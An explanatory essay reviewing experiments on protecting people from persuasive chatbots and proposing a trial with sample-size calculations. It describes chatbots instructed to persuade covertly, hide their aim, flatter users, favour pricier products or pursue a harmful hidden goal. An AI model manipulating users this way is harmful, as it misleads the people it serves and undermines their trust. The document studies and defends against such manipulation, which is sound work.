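In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (September 2026) reported two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants typed to a chatbot that tried to change their views on housing or another political topic. Some first read a short warning that such systems can sound confident, be instructed to persuade, and present only one side. The warning cut the chatbot's effect by 48% (plausible range 37 to 60%), or about 2 points out of 100.

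This is strong evidence that a few sentences can help, because the researchers randomly assigned the warning and the result was similar across topics. Also telling people which side the chatbot would take made no detectable further difference. General trust in AI fell by less than a point out of 100, which could be due to chance, so the warning didn't work by putting people off AI altogether. But participants read it just before the conversation and the study had no later test, so it may have worked more as a reminder than as a lesson.

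*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that people were also harder to persuade when they knew the speaker's purpose. In the experiment, 1,500 British adults typed to a chatbot that argued for a campaign's policy. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when people saw no notice and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. Nearly everyone already knew it was AI, so the label gave them no new information. A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim. Their opinions moved by only 6.3 points, and they reported arguing back more. Few listeners will see an operator's instructions, but a teacher could show a class some examples.

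Live help had the largest effect. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a chat program that labelled manipulative messages as they appeared, highlighted the relevant words and explained what the chatbot's aim might be. Among 488 people who asked a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim for advice, those with the labels moved 78% less towards that aim. However, the program pointed out the manipulation for them, and the experiment didn't test whether they could recognise it without help. In an earlier trial with 12 people, users liked short labels beside the messages but mostly ignored a detailed panel. One said of the chatbot, "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how". Labels like these could be useful in a course if the teacher gradually removed them.

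Only one of the 2026 experiments compared a lesson beforehand with help during the conversation. In Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), *AI Watchdog*, 150 Americans planned a trip and researched a presentation with a text chatbot that sometimes flattered them, favoured a brand or slipped in topics they hadn't raised. People with no help followed 71.7% of its slanted suggestions. Those who had read a briefing on such tactics followed 60.0%, and those who had also written their own example followed 59.3%. People who saw a cartoon dog that barked when it detected a tactic followed 53.7%. When people had to write a reply to the dog before continuing, they followed 63.0%.

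With 30 people in each group, only the dog without the compulsory reply clearly worked better than no help. The briefings had an effect size (d) of about 0.6, which would be useful if a larger trial confirmed it. In a choice between two real hotels, the chatbot warmly recommended the one that cost more and had lower ratings. Half the people without help picked it, compared with 13% of those with the barking dog.

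Participants could click a flag whenever they thought the chatbot was using one of these tactics, but 80% never flagged a manipulative message. The dog reduced how often people followed the chatbot without making them flag more messages. Presumably people can also notice a tactic and give in anyway. A course that tests only whether students can name tactics may therefore not show whether they can resist them.

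In the experiments with warnings, disclosed instructions and live labels, the chatbot always tried to sway people, so being swayed less always counted as success. *AI Watchdog* likewise counted only the slanted suggestions in its main measure of behaviour. A person who ignored everything would have done very well in all four.

### Measuring judgement instead of suspicion

In this invented example, a voice assistant gives equal amounts of good and bad advice. Before any training, people accept 80% of the good advice and 60% of the bad. After one course, they trust the assistant less and accept 60% of the good and 40% of the bad. If they take a different course instead, they still accept 80% of the good but only 40% of the bad. Both courses cut acceptance of bad advice by 20 points, so the courses would score the same on a test that included only bad advice. The table counts accepting good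 advice and rejecting bad advice as right decisions.

| | Good advice accepted | Bad advice accepted | Right decisions if half the advice is good | Right decisions if 90% is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before either course | 80% | 60% | 60% | 76% |
| After the course that lowers trust | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| After the course that improves judgement | 80% | 40% | 70% | 78% |

The course that lowers trust gains nothing when half the advice is good, because people reject one good recommendation for every bad one. If the assistant is right nine times out of ten, the course leaves them considerably worse off. A successful course should therefore widen the gap between how often people accept good advice and how often they accept bad advice. In this example, the first course leaves the gap at 20 points, while the second widens it to 40. Trust may also fall, and it should if the assistant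 is poor, but a fall in trust alone doesn't make a course successful.

### A test that could settle it

A decisive trial would randomly assign people to a course on recognising and resisting persuasion or to an equally long lesson on something harmless, such as how to phrase commands, so that both groups finish believing they have learned something about voice assistants. The course should include spoken practice, since the Würzburg results suggest that reading isn't enough. A third group could only hear a warning like Orchinik and Rand's. If the 25-minute course works no better than the half-minute warning, schools and libraries should use the warning.

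Everyone would then talk to a live voice AI while choosing 16 products for an invented household with written requirements, so that each choice had a right answer. The AI would recommend the right product for eight of the choices and a wrong one for the other eight. It could talk freely, but the researchers would fix each recommendation and the facts behind it, and check the recordings to make sure it kept to them. Participants could look at a specification sheet and would earn a bonus for every right choice. The products would also be invented, so bad advice would cost people no more than a small part of the bonus.

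Half of the good recommendations and half of the bad ones would come in a warm or urgent voice, and the rest in a plain one, so that researchers could measure the influence of the voice itself. If people accepted 70% of the warm recommendations and 60% of the equally good plain ones, the warm voice would have raised acceptance by 10 percentage points. A good course would bring that difference close to zero. If it fell below zero, people would have started rejecting advice because it sounded warm. Between purchases, the AI could also ask personal questions unrelated to the task, and the researchers could count how many people answered.

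A month later, the same people would face new products and a different voice, with no reminder of the course. Some could get an unannounced call, as in Chen's test attacks, if they had agreed at the start that researchers might contact them. The researchers would publish their main measure before collecting data, so they couldn't pick whichever of a dozen ratings had improved.

### How many people it would take

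The number of people in each group depends on the smallest effect the researchers want to be able to detect. With two equal groups, the usual formula is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 comes from requiring an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists, called 80% power. For a d of 0.4, this gives 2 × 7.84 ÷ 0.16, or 98 people per group.

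| Effect to detect (d) | People per group |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 392 |
| 0.25 | 251 |
| 0.4 | 98 |
| 0.6 | 44 |

If a quarter of participants dropped out before the retest, the researchers would need to recruit about 131 per group to keep 98. With two groups of 35, about the size of each Würzburg sample, they could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.67 or larger.

Even 98 people may be too few. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, showing people the chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect, but opinions varied so much from person to person that the reduction had a d of only 0.25. Averaging 16 decisions per person should give a steadier measure than a single opinion, so the course might produce a larger d. A small pilot could measure how much the scores vary before anyone pays for the full trial. Comparing the course with the warning would probably take even more people,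 since both might work.

A trial in schools would usually assign whole classes to a lesson, and pupils in the same class tend to get similar scores. If 5% of the variation in scores lay between classes of 25, each group would need about 2.2 times as many pupils as in a trial that assigned pupils individually, or roughly 216 pupils in nine classes.

### A smaller version for a classroom

Suppose a library runs the course for Owen's mother and 19 other people. The teacher can draw names from a hat to give ten of them the lesson this week and the other ten next week. Between the two sessions, all 20 hear 12 recorded recommendations, six good and six bad, and decide what to do with a specification sheet in front of them. Groups of ten are far too small to show whether the course works, unless its effect is enormous, but the teacher can see what kind of mistakes each person makes.

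If Owen's mother rejects all 12 recommendations, she gets six right, the same score she would get by accepting them all. The teacher can then go through the six good ones with her and ask which details on the specification sheet were reasons to accept them.
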